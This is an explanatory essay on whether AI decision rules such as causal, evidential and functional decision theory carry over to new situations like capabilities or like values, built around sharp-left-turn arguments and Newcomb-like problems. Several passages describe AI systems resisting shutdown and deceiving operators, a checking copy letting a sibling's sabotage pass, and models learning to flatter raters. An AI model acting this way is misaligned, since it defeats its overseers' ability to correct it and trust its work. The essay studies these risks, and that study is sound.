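# Whether AI decision rules generalize like capabilities or like values

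## The claim and the decision rules it is applied to

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals and keep to the limits that their developers intended. A system's alignment is the degree to which it does this, and its capabilities are what it is able to do, such as predict, plan or prove a theorem. Researchers have long disagreed about what happens when a trained system meets situations unlike those in its training. Some hold that its capabilities carry over to new situations more reliably than its alignment does. Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), wrote that "capabilities generalize further than alignment", and called the point where capabilities will supposedly generalize and alignment will not the "sharp left turn". Others argue the reverse, and the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* sets out both cases.

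The dispute is mostly about goals. It is less obvious what the claim implies for a decision rule, the way a system gets from its beliefs and goals to a choice. Two systems with the same beliefs and goals can still choose differently if one treats its own choice as evidence about what its copies will do and the other does not. Choosing correctly in such cases looks like a skill, and skills supposedly carry over. But *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) observes that decades of debate have produced no consensus on which rule is right. That lack of consensus makes a decision rule look more like a value.

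*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the general claim with a hypothetical AI assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she met friends at restaurants. When the pandemic arrives, Alice asks for a video call. The assistant understands the request but keeps pushing the Thai restaurant, and in the paper's sample dialogue it even tells her that vaccinated people cannot catch COVID. It can still schedule and converse well, but it uses those skills to book restaurants, while the developers had meant it to arrange whatever Alice preferred.

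Before the pandemic both goals led to the same bookings, so feedback on the bookings could not distinguish them. Shah and colleagues describe the general pattern as two functions that both score well on the training data but differ on later data. Which one a training run produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as a neural network's random starting values. They count a failure as a failure of goals only if the system was able to do what was intended. An assistant that reacted to the pandemic by booking nothing, or booking at random, would have lost a capability instead.

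### Prediction error and reward

A large language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then uses the actual next word in the text to compute a prediction error, which is large when the model gave that word a low probability. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text.

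Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining, as part of post-training. The model attempts a task, and a grader (a person, a test program or another model) gives the attempt a score, called the reward. Training uses these scores to change the model's policy, meaning its probabilities of taking each action in each situation. In one common version, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the program subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. Attempts that scored above the average then become more probable, and those below it less probable. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026) used this version on a model from the company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the same order, with pretraining followed by post-training meant to bring the model's behavior into line with a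 written statement of values.

Prediction error and reward correct different mistakes. A model that predicts water will boil at 50 degrees at sea level will mispredict many sentences, whatever its developers want from it. Reward corrects only what a grader scores, and Alice's bookings from before the pandemic would be the same under either goal, so a grader who looks at them can't tell the goals apart.

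### Newcomb's problem

Decision theorists compare rules by working out which act each one recommends in a fully described situation. Their standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put $1,000,000 in box B only if the guess was that the agent would take box B alone. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

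Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that says to pick the act that would be the best news about the outcome. News that the agent had taken only box B would make it 99% likely that the box was full. News that the agent had taken both would make it 99% likely that the box was empty. So the expected winnings, each possible sum weighted by its probability, are:

- box B alone: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
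- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

EDT recommends taking only one box, and with these sums it does so whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to pick the act with the best expected effects. By the time the agent chooses, the predictor has gone and the contents of box B are fixed. Write *p* for the probability that the box is full, whatever that probability may be:

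- box B alone: *p* × $1,000,000
- both boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of *p*, so CDT recommends both.

In the notation Sjölander borrows from statistics, EDT ranks an act *a* by E(*U* | *a*), the average utility among cases where the agent does *a*. CDT ranks it by E(*U* | do(*a*)), the average utility if an outside intervention set the act to *a* without changing anything the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* draws the same distinction. Both rules let the probability of an outcome depend on the option, but CDT takes that dependence to be causal "rather than merely evidential".

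In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow CDT predictably get $1,000, and agents who follow EDT usually get $1 million. Defenders of CDT answer that the game rewards irrational people, and that one can always invent a game that does so. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such games can be invented. A predictor could pay whoever picks the act that comes first alphabetically, and nobody would conclude that alphabetical order is the rational way to choose. But they argue that Newcomb's predictor pays for a predicted choice, however the agent arrives at it, and that any agent can make that choice.

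### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

Predictors this reliable are scarce. Copies are not, at least among AI systems, since a developer can run thousands of instances of one model at once. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* sets the points as follows, counted for the model whose choice is in the left column:

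| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Model cooperates** | 1 | −1 |
| **Model defects** | 2 | 0 |

Cooperating means giving up one point so that the copy gets two. The model and its copy choose separately and cannot communicate, so the model's choice has no causal effect on the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating earns the model 2*p* − 1 points on average and defecting earns it 2*p*. Defecting is one point better whatever *p* is, so CDT recommends it.

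Under EDT, the model's own choice is evidence about the copy's choice. If the two choices are certain to match, cooperating yields 1 point and defecting yields 0, so EDT recommends cooperation. With these payoffs, EDT still recommends cooperation when a match is uncertain, as long as the probability of a match, given either choice, is above 75%.

Real copies of a language model share a policy, but their choices may not match because a model's output involves a random draw. If the shared policy cooperates with probability *x*, each copy can expect *x*² − *x*(1 − *x*) + 2*x*(1 − *x*) points, which simplifies to *x*. The copies therefore earn the most together if they always cooperate. Yet if one copy alone switched from cooperating to defecting while the other's policy stayed the same, it would gain a point.

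### Functional decision theory, and how often the rules disagree

Newcomb's problem and the twin prisoner's dilemma are Newcomb-like problems, decisions in which the choice correlates with the outcome in some way other than through its effects. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* describes voting as perhaps the most realistic human example. One ballot will almost never swing an election, but many people who think like the voter are deciding at the same time whether to turn out.

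Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a further rule for such cases, functional decision theory (FDT), under which an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision algorithm wherever anything runs or predicts that algorithm. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work, both will show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither causes the other's answer. An FDT agent takes one box and cooperates with its twin, as an EDT agent does.

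FDT and EDT recommend different actions in a case called XOR blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumor of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A predictor who knows whether the rumor is true, and who never lies, sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if there are no termites and the homeowner will pay, or if there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. An EDT agent who receives the letter pays, because a letter followed by a payment means that there are no termites. An FDT agent refuses, because its algorithm's output affects when letters come but not whether the house has termites. If the rumor has a 10% chance of being true and the predictor makes no mistakes, homeowners disposed to pay expect to lose $100,900, while those disposed to refuse expect to lose $100,000. A CDT agent also refuses, for the simpler reason that sending money to a blackmailer does not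 remove termites.

FDT can also disagree with both older theories. If both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, CDT and EDT recommend taking both boxes. FDT still recommends leaving the $1,000, because an agent disposed to leave it is the kind that finds the box full. Many people find this hard to accept. Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that nobody has a general method for working out which facts in the world depend on an algorithm's output.

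The three rules agree on most choices. Suppose someone has read a forecast giving a 60% chance of rain, and getting soaked would be ten times as bad for them as carrying an umbrella. If carrying it is a certain loss of 1 unit, leaving it behind is an expected loss of 6. Taking the umbrella doesn't cause rain, and it isn't evidence of rain to someone who already knows the forecast. The rain also doesn't depend on anything that runs or predicts the person's decision algorithm. All three rules therefore use the same 60% and recommend the umbrella. Yudkowsky and Soares state the general condition that the rules agree whenever everything that correlates with the act does so because the act causes it. Observing an agent make even thousands of choices like this one would therefore not show which rule it follows.

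### What depends on the answer

Anthropic tests its models' reasoning on these problems because the results may indicate how future systems will deal with copies of themselves. Models that lean toward EDT might cooperate with one another without any direct interaction. Suppose a developer has one copy of a model write software and another copy check it for sabotage. A checker that reasons evidentially might take its own leniency as a sign that the other copies will be lenient too, which gives it a reason to let sabotage pass if the copies share a goal that their developer does not. If it reasoned causally, it would have no reason to treat its leniency as evidence about the writer. Anthropic lists the difficulty of using such models to monitor themselves as a possible risk, but also notes that other agents might find it easier to cooperate with them.

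Developers also need to know whether they have to choose an AI's decision rule deliberately. Oesterheld (2019) points out in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* that finding the right decision theory and implementing one in a machine are separate problems. If the rule improves with general competence, as arithmetic does, developers can leave it alone and expect more capable systems to make better decisions. If it behaves like a goal, leaving it alone means accepting whatever rule training happens to produce.

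A high score on a decision theory exam would not settle which of these is true, because a system can know what CDT recommends in Newcomb's problem without following CDT. DTBench, a benchmark of questions on Newcomb-like problems, tests knowledge and preference separately. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes the benchmark's results, describes one set of questions that have objectively correct answers and another set that ask which act a model favors and have no correct answers. The first set measures decision-theoretic competence, and the second measures decision-theoretic attitude.

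### Four tests

One test of whether a decision rule generalizes like a capability or like a value is whether capable systems converge on it regardless of what their developers wanted. Competent systems agree about arithmetic because wrong answers lead to failure in every setting. If systems from developers with different aims and different training data all arrived at the same decision rule as they improved, that would suggest the rule generalizes like a capability. If they arrived at different rules, or each adopted the rule its training favored, decision rules would look like values. Agreement among systems that learned from the same texts is much weaker evidence, since they may have picked up a shared opinion.

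The effect of training on a wrong decision rule depends on whether ordinary feedback penalizes it. "Wrong" here means wrong by the developers' standards, since philosophers disagree about which rule is right. If prediction error and everyday rewards reliably penalize such a rule, it should fade during training without anyone trying to remove it. If agents with different rules get the same feedback, as with Alice's assistant before the pandemic, something other than the feedback will determine the rule. Feedback might also strongly favor a rule the developers do not want, in which case more training would make matters worse.

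One test is whether a model's decision rule can change without harming its competence, as a goal can. The assistant could have had a different goal and been just as good at booking tables. If researchers can train a model to switch from evidential decision theory (EDT) to causal decision theory (CDT), and it still works out correctly what each theory recommends, then its preference between the theories is separable from its skill in reasoning about them. If every attempt to change the rule also damaged the reasoning, that would suggest the two are one ability.

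One test is whether a trained rule survives a gain in capability. Suppose developers train a model to cooperate with its copies and then make it far better at mathematics and programming. If it still cooperates, including in situations unlike those it was trained on, then developers can install a decision rule and rely on it, and the general claim fails for rules of this kind. If the rule doesn't survive, the result depends on what replaces it. If models trained on opposite rules end up with the same one, that would suggest that competence determines the rule. If they end up with various rules nobody intended, that would be a case of what Soares predicts.

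## Arguments that competence outruns goals, and the replies

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky both published the case for the general claim in 2022, when they were colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky's version is part of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Neither of them numbered the steps, but the argument has roughly five premises:

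1. A small core of general methods underlies competence in most fields, and many kinds of training lead an AI to it.
2. The world corrects false beliefs, because they produce wrong predictions and failed plans.
3. The world does not correct goals in this way. Many goals fit the feedback an AI gets in training, and nothing outside that feedback favors the one its developers meant.
4. At some point an AI's competence will reach far beyond its training and give it options that the training never covered.
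5. Greater competence gives an AI reasons to get around the limits its developers set, such as letting them shut it down.

If all five are true, an AI can behave well throughout training and then stop behaving well at about the time it becomes far more capable, a change known as the sharp left turn.

Soares illustrates this argument with a fictional team called OpenMind, which trains AI systems in video games and other simulations. The systems learn to pursue objectives described in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft. They also learn to answer moral questions as well as they answer other questions, and the team concludes that alignment was easy. Then one system becomes competent far outside its training. It still applies the lesson that it shouldn't talk itself into believing bad situations are unlikely, but its readiness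 to let people remove it does not carry over. It starts trying to avoid shutdown, and deceives its operators where that helps. Soares has in mind the kind of general intelligence that humans have and chimpanzees lack, and the system does not have to rewrite its own code for any of this to happen.

### Three readings of "further"

"Capabilities generalize further than alignment" could mean that a system starts out with both skills and values, but its skills work in more environments than its values do. For example, a doctor posted abroad might go on diagnosing patients correctly but stop being honest with them.

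The claim that competence outruns goals could also mean that training produces general competence by default, but not the intended values. A system may then seem honest in training without ever having valued honesty. Alice's assistant failed in this way. Its goal of booking restaurants carried over into the pandemic, but its developers had never wanted it to have that goal.

The claim that competence outruns goals could also mean that a system has the intended values at first, but loses them or stops acting on them as it becomes much more capable.

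Each reading needs its own evidence. Researchers could check the claim about environments by testing one trained model's skills and values in unfamiliar situations. Testing the claim about default acquisition would require training many models and seeing how often they acquire the intended value. Testing the claim about survival would require making an aligned model much more capable and then testing it again. Soares makes the last two claims in a single post, arguing that the jump in capability reveals that the system's alignment was shallow, and that the jump is also liable to break whatever alignment was there.

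### A common core of competence

Soares thinks that accurate and useful thinking has a simple structure, much as a few laws of arithmetic determine what happens when four people pool their bags of apples and divide them between two. He compares this structure to a well that a system slides into from many starting points, because very different training scenarios would all push an AI toward it. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* gives the example of humans, who use the same brains for astrophysics and category theory even though evolution never selected anyone for either. Developers also can't easily confine a skill to the uses they want. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

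The core does not determine what the system is trying to achieve. Soares calls this a free parameter, and says that nothing pulls a system's objectives toward the ones its developers prefer as strongly as systems are pulled toward the core.

The argument about the core is a good argument that training will produce competence by default, and it explains why skills generalize so far. It does much less to show that values work in fewer environments, because it gives no reason for a value, once acquired, to stop applying outside the training data. A system that wants something can want it anywhere it can recognize it, and a more competent system will recognize it in more places.

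Ramana Kumar's *Will capabilities generalise more* (2022) collects nine arguments for the general claim and seven against it, and two of those against it concern the core. One is that perfect planning takes more computation than any real system has. Real systems use other methods, which may not divide neatly into skills and a goal, in which case there is no separate goal to set wrongly. The other is that AI might be very useful without pursuing goals, for example as a physics simulator or a chip designer. This second argument is less reassuring than it was in 2022, because developers now train language models to work as agents that pursue objectives over long tasks.

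A reader of Soares's post argued that AI systems might become superhuman scientists long before they become single-minded about goals, even if doing science well and pursuing a goal relentlessly share one underlying structure. By analogy, someone before the industrial revolution might have argued that matter and energy are fundamentally the same thing, so people who learned to harness vast amounts of energy would soon be creating vast amounts of matter. The premise is true, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because making even a little matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

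### Whether anything corrects goals

Yudkowsky summarizes the second premise by saying that "reality hits back" at wrong predictions. This corrects methods as well as individual beliefs, because a faulty way of updating on evidence causes errors in many predictions, and training to reduce those errors repairs it. In his account, questions about what the world is like and how to find out have something like a single answer, and training pushes systems toward it.

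Goals have no such single answer. Yudkowsky adds that many different goals are stable under reflection, meaning that a system with one of them would keep it after thinking carefully about whether to. More thinking therefore does not make systems with different goals converge. This argument supports the claim about default acquisition and is the part of the case that depends least on predictions about future AI.

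One objection Kumar lists is that developers can correct goals too. They collect data on what people prefer, compute an error from it, and train on that error just as they train on the error in predicting text. As models improve, they can also help produce more and better preference data. On this view, the developers' feedback is as powerful as the world's.

The usual reply is that such training corrects a system toward the feedback, which can differ from what the developers want. Yudkowsky stresses that human raters make systematic errors, which a system can learn to predict. Suppose people compare 10,000 pairs of answers, and in 100 of them they pick the flattering answer over the accurate one. A model that predicts the raters' choices can match all 10,000, while a model that always picks the accurate answer will match 9,900. Further training on the same data favors the model that predicts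 the raters. Developers who noticed the flattery could fix the data, but this only corrects the errors they notice, and people often can't tell where a system went wrong even in hindsight.

A system trained on imperfect feedback will not necessarily come to pursue the feedback itself. In the discussion of Kumar's list, a commenter pointed out that reward changes how a system thinks and acts without necessarily making it want reward. For example, penalizing an AI for lying makes the computations that led to the lie less likely to recur, but the AI might become honest or develop some stranger habit that avoids the penalty. This reply makes it harder to infer from the quality of the feedback whether a system's goal will be good or bad.

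Preference data corrects goals to some extent, but it is less accurate than feedback from the world and covers only the cases that someone rated.

### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Beren Millidge argues for the opposite of the general claim in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024). He starts from a remark in a paper on training with human feedback. That kind of training often uses a reward model, a component that learns from people's ratings to predict how good an output is. The paper's authors conjectured that the reward model usually generalizes better than the policy that produces the outputs. Millidge takes this as a sign that judging is easier than doing, and gives five reasons to think so:

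- Reward models work well even when they are very small, sometimes a single extra layer on top of a language model. Language models also judge whether situations are ethical about as well as people do, because their training text is full of people discussing values.
- A system that is unsure whether an outcome is good can treat it as bad and usually do fine. A system that is unsure how to bring an outcome about has no such simple fallback.
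- Checking a solution often takes much less computation than finding one, as with mathematical proofs.
- Most human problems come from not knowing what one wants or not being able to get it. Few come from mistaking a bad situation for a good one.
- Young children know very well what they want, even in new situations, and are much worse at getting it.

These reasons count heavily against the claim that values work in fewer environments than skills. People have firm opinions about outcomes that nobody knows how to produce. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes gives the example of a "super-plague", which he opposes but doesn't know how to make. If a system can learn a preference like that from people, the preference extends beyond what the system can do.

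Good answers to moral questions are weaker evidence of what a system will pursue than of what it can recognize. Recognizing a bad outcome is itself a capability, and a con artist may be an excellent judge of what honest people would do. Soares anticipated this evidence two years earlier, writing that such answers are not much evidence either way. He compared the case to chimpanzees, which follow human cues more easily than squirrels do. A chimpanzee with enhanced intelligence would still be no more likely than an enhanced squirrel to give up its hunger drive after learning what evolution had selected it for.

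Millidge has a partial answer, since developers use a reward model's scores in training, and those scores shape what the system does. But he concedes that a policy trained hard enough against a reward model can find outputs that the model wrongly scores highly. He also says he does not fully understand how training instills values in the part of a system that acts from learned habit without explicit planning.

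The analogy with proofs is weaker than it looks. A proof checker applies a fixed standard to a complete proof. Judging an outcome may be easy once it has been described, but someone checking an AI's plan for a new technology first has to predict what the outcome will be. Yudkowsky argues that people will be unable to make that prediction for the plans that matter most.

### Evolution as a precedent

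Natural selection favors genes according to how well they get passed on, including through relatives, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that human evolution is the only observed case of an optimization process producing general intelligence, and that the result did not pursue what the process had selected for. Apes could not reason about fitness, but they ate because they were hungry and mated because it felt good, and both behaviors spread their genes. Humans can reason about fitness, yet they invented condoms and resist giving up good food to maximize their number of descendants. As humans become cleverer, they try to make their beliefs more accurate, but they do not try to make their desires match natural selection's criterion.

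Yudkowsky expects a sharp gain in AI capability to break many safeguards at once, and he bases this on the same history. Human behavior diverged from genetic fitness long after farming began, when contraception and many other technologies arrived within a short period and several things that had kept behavior in line with fitness stopped working at the same time.

Taken at face value, the history of human evolution supports the claim about default acquisition. Humans never had the goal of maximizing their genetic fitness, so they can't be an example of a species losing a goal it once had. Their behavior matched that goal only under the old conditions, and it changed when the conditions did.

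Some people dispute that the match broke down at all. According to Byrnes, Katja Grace and Jacob Cannell think evolution did rather well. Humans have not gone extinct, most of them still want children, and their descendants may one day spread through space. Birth rates below replacement in most countries are evidence against this view, but less decisive than the condom example suggests.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes the analogy between evolution and AI training, arguing that human capabilities jumped for reasons specific to evolution. An animal learns far more during its life than evolution can write into its genes, but almost all of that learning disappears when it dies, so each generation starts from about the same place. Once humans could pass on large amounts of what they had learned, each generation could build on the last,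 and their capabilities grew much faster than their genes changed. AI training has no similar loss of learning to overcome, because training changes the model directly, developers keep the result, and language models already learn from accumulated human writing.

Other animals also teach their young, but none of them have built rockets, so the transmission of knowledge may not be the whole explanation. Pope accepts that AI systems could speed up their own progress by doing AI research or seeking out new training data. But he expects alignment techniques to mostly keep working after either kind of jump, according to a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence*. Researchers can already experiment with both processes in existing systems.

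Pope's argument is strongest against the premise that a sudden jump is coming. It also removes most of the support that the general claim gets from human history. It doesn't affect the argument that the world corrects beliefs but not goals, because that argument doesn't depend on human evolution.

Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a loose analogy for AI training. He would compare the genome to the code that developers write, and learning within a lifetime to the training run. On that comparison, someone who grows up with ice cream and likes it is the product of a new training run in a new environment, not a finished model that meets something unfamiliar. The claim that competence outruns goals is mostly about finished models.

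### Whether values survive a jump

The argument that a gain in capability would destroy good values relies on the fifth premise, about conflict. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't achieve much once it is off. Yudkowsky compares training a capable AI to accept shutdown with training a system on a lot of arithmetic and then asking it to treat 222 + 222 = 555 as true. The exception may last within the training problems, but outside them, the general method that makes the system good at arithmetic works against the exception.

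This argument gives a reason to expect trained limits to fail when they get in the way of other goals, but it doesn't show that values in general will fail. As it becomes more capable, a system that cares about people's welfare has the same reason to protect that value as any other goal. The premise about conflict is therefore a much stronger reason to expect obedience and restraint to fail than to expect the system's ultimate goals to fail.

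Byrnes tries to reconcile the two sides by asking how much a system learns on its own. He describes open-ended progress as a cycle in which people generate ideas, select the good ones, and build on them. Mathematicians can do this in a closed room with paper and pens, and come out knowing things that nobody taught them. A system that runs the cycle on its own keeps discovering new options and new ways of describing the world, and its original values have to apply to them.

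He illustrates this with a story about a demigod called Ev, who takes the place of evolution. Ev designs the human brain with a powerful learning method and a set of innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests her humans in the Africa of 100,000 years ago, where the drives lead them to act in ways that spread their genes. She leaves and returns in 2025. Their brains are basically the same, but they are eating ice cream, playing video games, and taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them. Ev had never made genetic fitness an explicit goal in their minds. This made little difference in Africa, but it mattered more and more as humans remade their surroundings.

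According to Byrnes, the optimists imagine a system that people supervise closely. Whenever it discovers a new option, someone can say whether they want it, and a system that can recognize what people want will need less and less correction. The pessimists imagine a system left alone for the equivalent of Ev's 100,000 years. Both could be right about the case they have in mind, and they would then be disagreeing about how developers will use AI.

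Byrnes leans toward pessimism because he expects people to build systems that run the whole cycle without human involvement. He finds it neither safe by default nor hopeless to have a system that applies its ability to rethink things only to the problems people give it, and never to its own motives. Developers might also do better than Ev by making the goal they want explicit in the AI's mind. The goal would then have to persist through every change in how the system understands the world, which has no historical precedent.

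In January 2025 Byrnes wrote that released models did not run the full cycle to any significant degree. A model could notice a mistake within a conversation but could not permanently revise what it knew. The cycle is easier to run in mathematics, where software can check a proof with certainty. Law, economics and philosophy have no such check, so a system has to judge for itself whether an idea makes sense.

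If the sharp left turn is still to come, good behavior in present models can't refute the claim about survival. Soares admits that this is inconvenient for his view, since people who are skeptical now are likely to stay skeptical until it is too late. He lists things that would change his mind, such as a better technical understanding of intelligence, or systems that pass important capability thresholds with no sharp left turn. Kumar's list includes a reason to expect useful evidence sooner. Because companies work hard to improve AI in every profitable field, progress in those fields should be fairly smooth, and developers could test their alignment methods on each generation of models before having to rely on them for the next.

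### Simplicity and self-correction

A 2026 argument for the general claim concerns the bias of neural network training toward simple functions. Among the functions that fit the training data, training tends to find one with a short description. For example, if each additional bit of description made a function half as likely to result, a function that took 20 more bits to describe would be about a million times less likely. This bias is one reason that networks learn general rules and don't just memorize examples, and it might seem to help values as much as skills.

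The argument is that a preference for simple functions helps an AI learn skills more than it helps it learn the intended goals. The world follows fairly simple laws, so the simplest function that fits a large amount of data about the world will contain a good description of it. The simplest function that fits people's ratings will also reproduce the raters' mistakes. A system that cared about what the raters meant would sometimes accept a lower score, for instance by telling someone an unwelcome truth. It might also spend effort considering whether to solve ten million calculus problems or do something more useful. A system with some other goal, better suited to doing calculus all day, would score slightly higher, so training would favor it.

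Competence doesn't depend on getting the training exactly right. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, it would recite weather records badly but would still know more than before. Even learning to deceive its grader may make a model cleverer. Almost any task rewards some general skill, but feedback rewards the intended values only if it is carefully designed.

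Competent systems also tend to repair their own skills after training. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers to problems with logarithms start with the digit 2. If it uses the rule to design a bridge and the bridge fails in a simulated storm, the model will look for the error, find the logarithm, and calculate it properly. Now suppose the model has learned to value kindness but also to want people to depend on it. It may notice this desire, but whether it wants to change the desire depends on what it already values. It might drop the desire, drop the kindness, or combine the two into something new, and there would be no similar failure to show which of these its developers would have chosen.

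This argument improves on the original because it doesn't rely on human evolution or need a sudden jump, since both effects would operate during ordinary training and use. It mainly supports the claim about default acquisition. The point about self-repair is also relevant to survival, because as a system becomes more capable, small flaws in its skills would shrink while those in its values could remain.

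One reply is that the intended values may have a short description. A language model has already learned a concept of what people value, so training only has to connect its behavior to that concept. Kumar's list offers some evidence that making this connection is cheap. Pretraining GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cost millions of dollars, while training it further to write summaries cost only thousands. But the model has also learned the concept of what raters approve of, which may be just as simple and fits the ratings better wherever the raters made mistakes. How much this matters depends on how common the mistakes are and how strongly training pushes the model to exploit them. If they are rare and training stops early, the two concepts may lead to almost the same behavior.

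Another reply is that a model could want to have the values its developers intended. It would then treat a mismatch as an error and try to fix it, much as it fixed the logarithm. This would give values the kind of external reference that skills have. But developers would first have to train that desire into the model and make it strong enough to override its other desires.

### What would have to hold for decision rules

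The general argument is about beliefs and goals, and a decision rule is neither of these. To support any prediction about decision rules, the argument would need further premises:

1. AI systems have decision rules that are stable enough to carry over. A model that reasons causally about one problem and evidentially about the next, depending on the wording, has no single rule to generalize.
2. The common core of competence leaves the decision rule open, as it leaves the goal open. If the core includes one particular rule, the argument predicts that capable systems will converge on it. Yudkowsky lists the question of which outputs will cause which results among those that have a single answer, so he places at least part of choosing well on the side of competence.
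3. Several decision rules fit the feedback that systems get in training, and neither prediction errors nor failed plans push a system toward the one its developers want.
4. The developers want a particular rule. Otherwise a system could end up with an unexpected rule, but not with a misaligned one.
5. Systems meet more decisions on which the rules disagree as they become more capable or as people use them more widely. If the rules went on recommending the same acts, it would make no practical difference which one a system had learned.

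Those five premises would be enough to support the claim that training does not produce the intended rule by default. The claim that a trained rule would not survive a jump in capability also requires the premise that a more competent system would find reasons to abandon the rule. A system judges any proposed change to its goals by the goals it already has, so it usually has a reason to keep them. For the added premise to hold, either a system must not have a similar reason to keep its decision rule, or greater competence must create some other pressure to change it.

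## Which parts of a decision rule the world corrects

To choose in a Newcomb-like problem, an agent has to know what each decision theory recommends and estimate how its choice correlates with things like a predictor's guess or a copy's move. It also needs a standard for which of those correlations should count in favor of an act. Under CDT only the act's effects count, under EDT every correlation counts, and under FDT only correlations that depend on the output of the agent's algorithm count.

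Training on text will teach a model what decision theories recommend. Philosophers have written a great deal about Newcomb's problem, and a model that associated CDT with taking one box would keep predicting that text badly. The same training can improve a model's estimates of how correlated agents' choices are. If two copies of a model make the same move in 95% of games and the model puts the probability at 50%, it will mispredict the records of those games.

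Prediction error can't correct every mistaken belief about correlations. An agent that always defects never sees what its copy does when the agent cooperates, so its guess about that case can stay wrong indefinitely. Nobody can check a correlation with agents too far away to observe. But these are gaps in the agent's knowledge of facts, and more data would help if anyone could get it.

More data would not correct the standard. Suppose an evidential agent and a causal agent both watch 1,000 rounds of Newcomb's problem, and both conclude from 990 correct predictions that the predictor is 99% accurate. The evidential agent takes one box and forecasts average winnings of $990,000. The causal agent takes both and forecasts $11,000. Over many rounds both forecasts come true, so neither agent has a prediction error to learn from. David Lewis defended taking both boxes in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981)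 and said that two-boxers had never claimed to be surprised by their modest winnings.

Training on philosophers' writing doesn't settle the matter for a language model either. The model has to reason like a two-boxer to predict Lewis's next sentence and like a one-boxer to predict Yudkowsky's, and it can become excellent at both. The mix of opinions in its training text may tilt it toward one side, but that would be absorbing an opinion rather than having an error corrected. The remaining things that could train the standard are rewards, deliberate instruction by developers, and the model's own reflection.

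### An agent that doesn't know its own odds

Someone who sees only an agent's actions may be unable to tell its standard from its estimates. The twin prisoner's dilemma shows why. As before, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Both players draw their moves from the same policy, which cooperates with probability *p*, and the agent does not know *p*. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* works out what EDT recommends under several beliefs about *p*.

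Suppose the agent is sure that *p* is either 0 or 1 but has no idea which. It can then infer the copy's move from its own. Cooperating means 1 point and defecting means 0, so it cooperates.

Now suppose it thinks that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Its move is still evidence, but weaker. Cooperation is more probable when *p* is high, so an agent that finds itself cooperating should raise its estimate of *p* from 1/2 to 2/3. An agent that finds itself defecting should lower the estimate to 1/3. The expected points are:

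- cooperate: 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3
- defect: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

So it defects. It also defects if it knows *p* exactly, because its move is then no evidence about the copy, and defecting is one point better, as it is for a CDT agent.

With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating when the agent's estimate of *p* would be higher by more than 1/2 after cooperating than after defecting. If the agent's beliefs about *p* have mean *m* and variance *v*, that difference equals *v* / (*m*(1 − *m*)). It is 1 for the agent who knows that *p* is either 0 or 1 but not which, 1/3 for the agent with the uniform belief, and 0 for the agent who knows *p*.

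A little experience can change the recommendation. Suppose an agent believes its policy cooperates either almost always or almost never (a beta distribution with both parameters at 0.1). It expects 0.83 points from cooperating and 0.17 from defecting, so it cooperates. It then sees that another run of the same policy cooperated in an earlier game. Now it expects 0.91 points from cooperating and 1.00 from defecting, so it defects. The agent still follows EDT and has only learned something about its own policy, though an observer might conclude that it had switched to CDT.

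Few agents could learn this kind of thing by introspection. Rock-paper-scissors players would have trouble saying how often they choose paper. But anyone who can run a model a thousand times can measure *p*, and a capable model might do so too. An EDT agent could therefore cooperate less with its copies as it becomes more competent, even if its standard doesn't change.

The smoking lesion, a standard problem that Sjölander uses as a running example, works similarly. A genetic lesion makes people more likely to smoke and more likely to get cancer. Suppose that smoking itself is harmless, half the population has the lesion, and 80% of carriers and 20% of the others smoke. If 50% of carriers and 10% of the others get cancer, then 42% of smokers get it and 18% of nonsmokers do. An EDT agent that enjoys smoking but knows only these statistics may give it up. But if the lesion works by producing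 a craving, an agent that has already noticed its craving learns nothing more about whether it has the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Decision theorists call this argument the tickle defense, and an EDT agent that uses it smokes, as a causal agent does.

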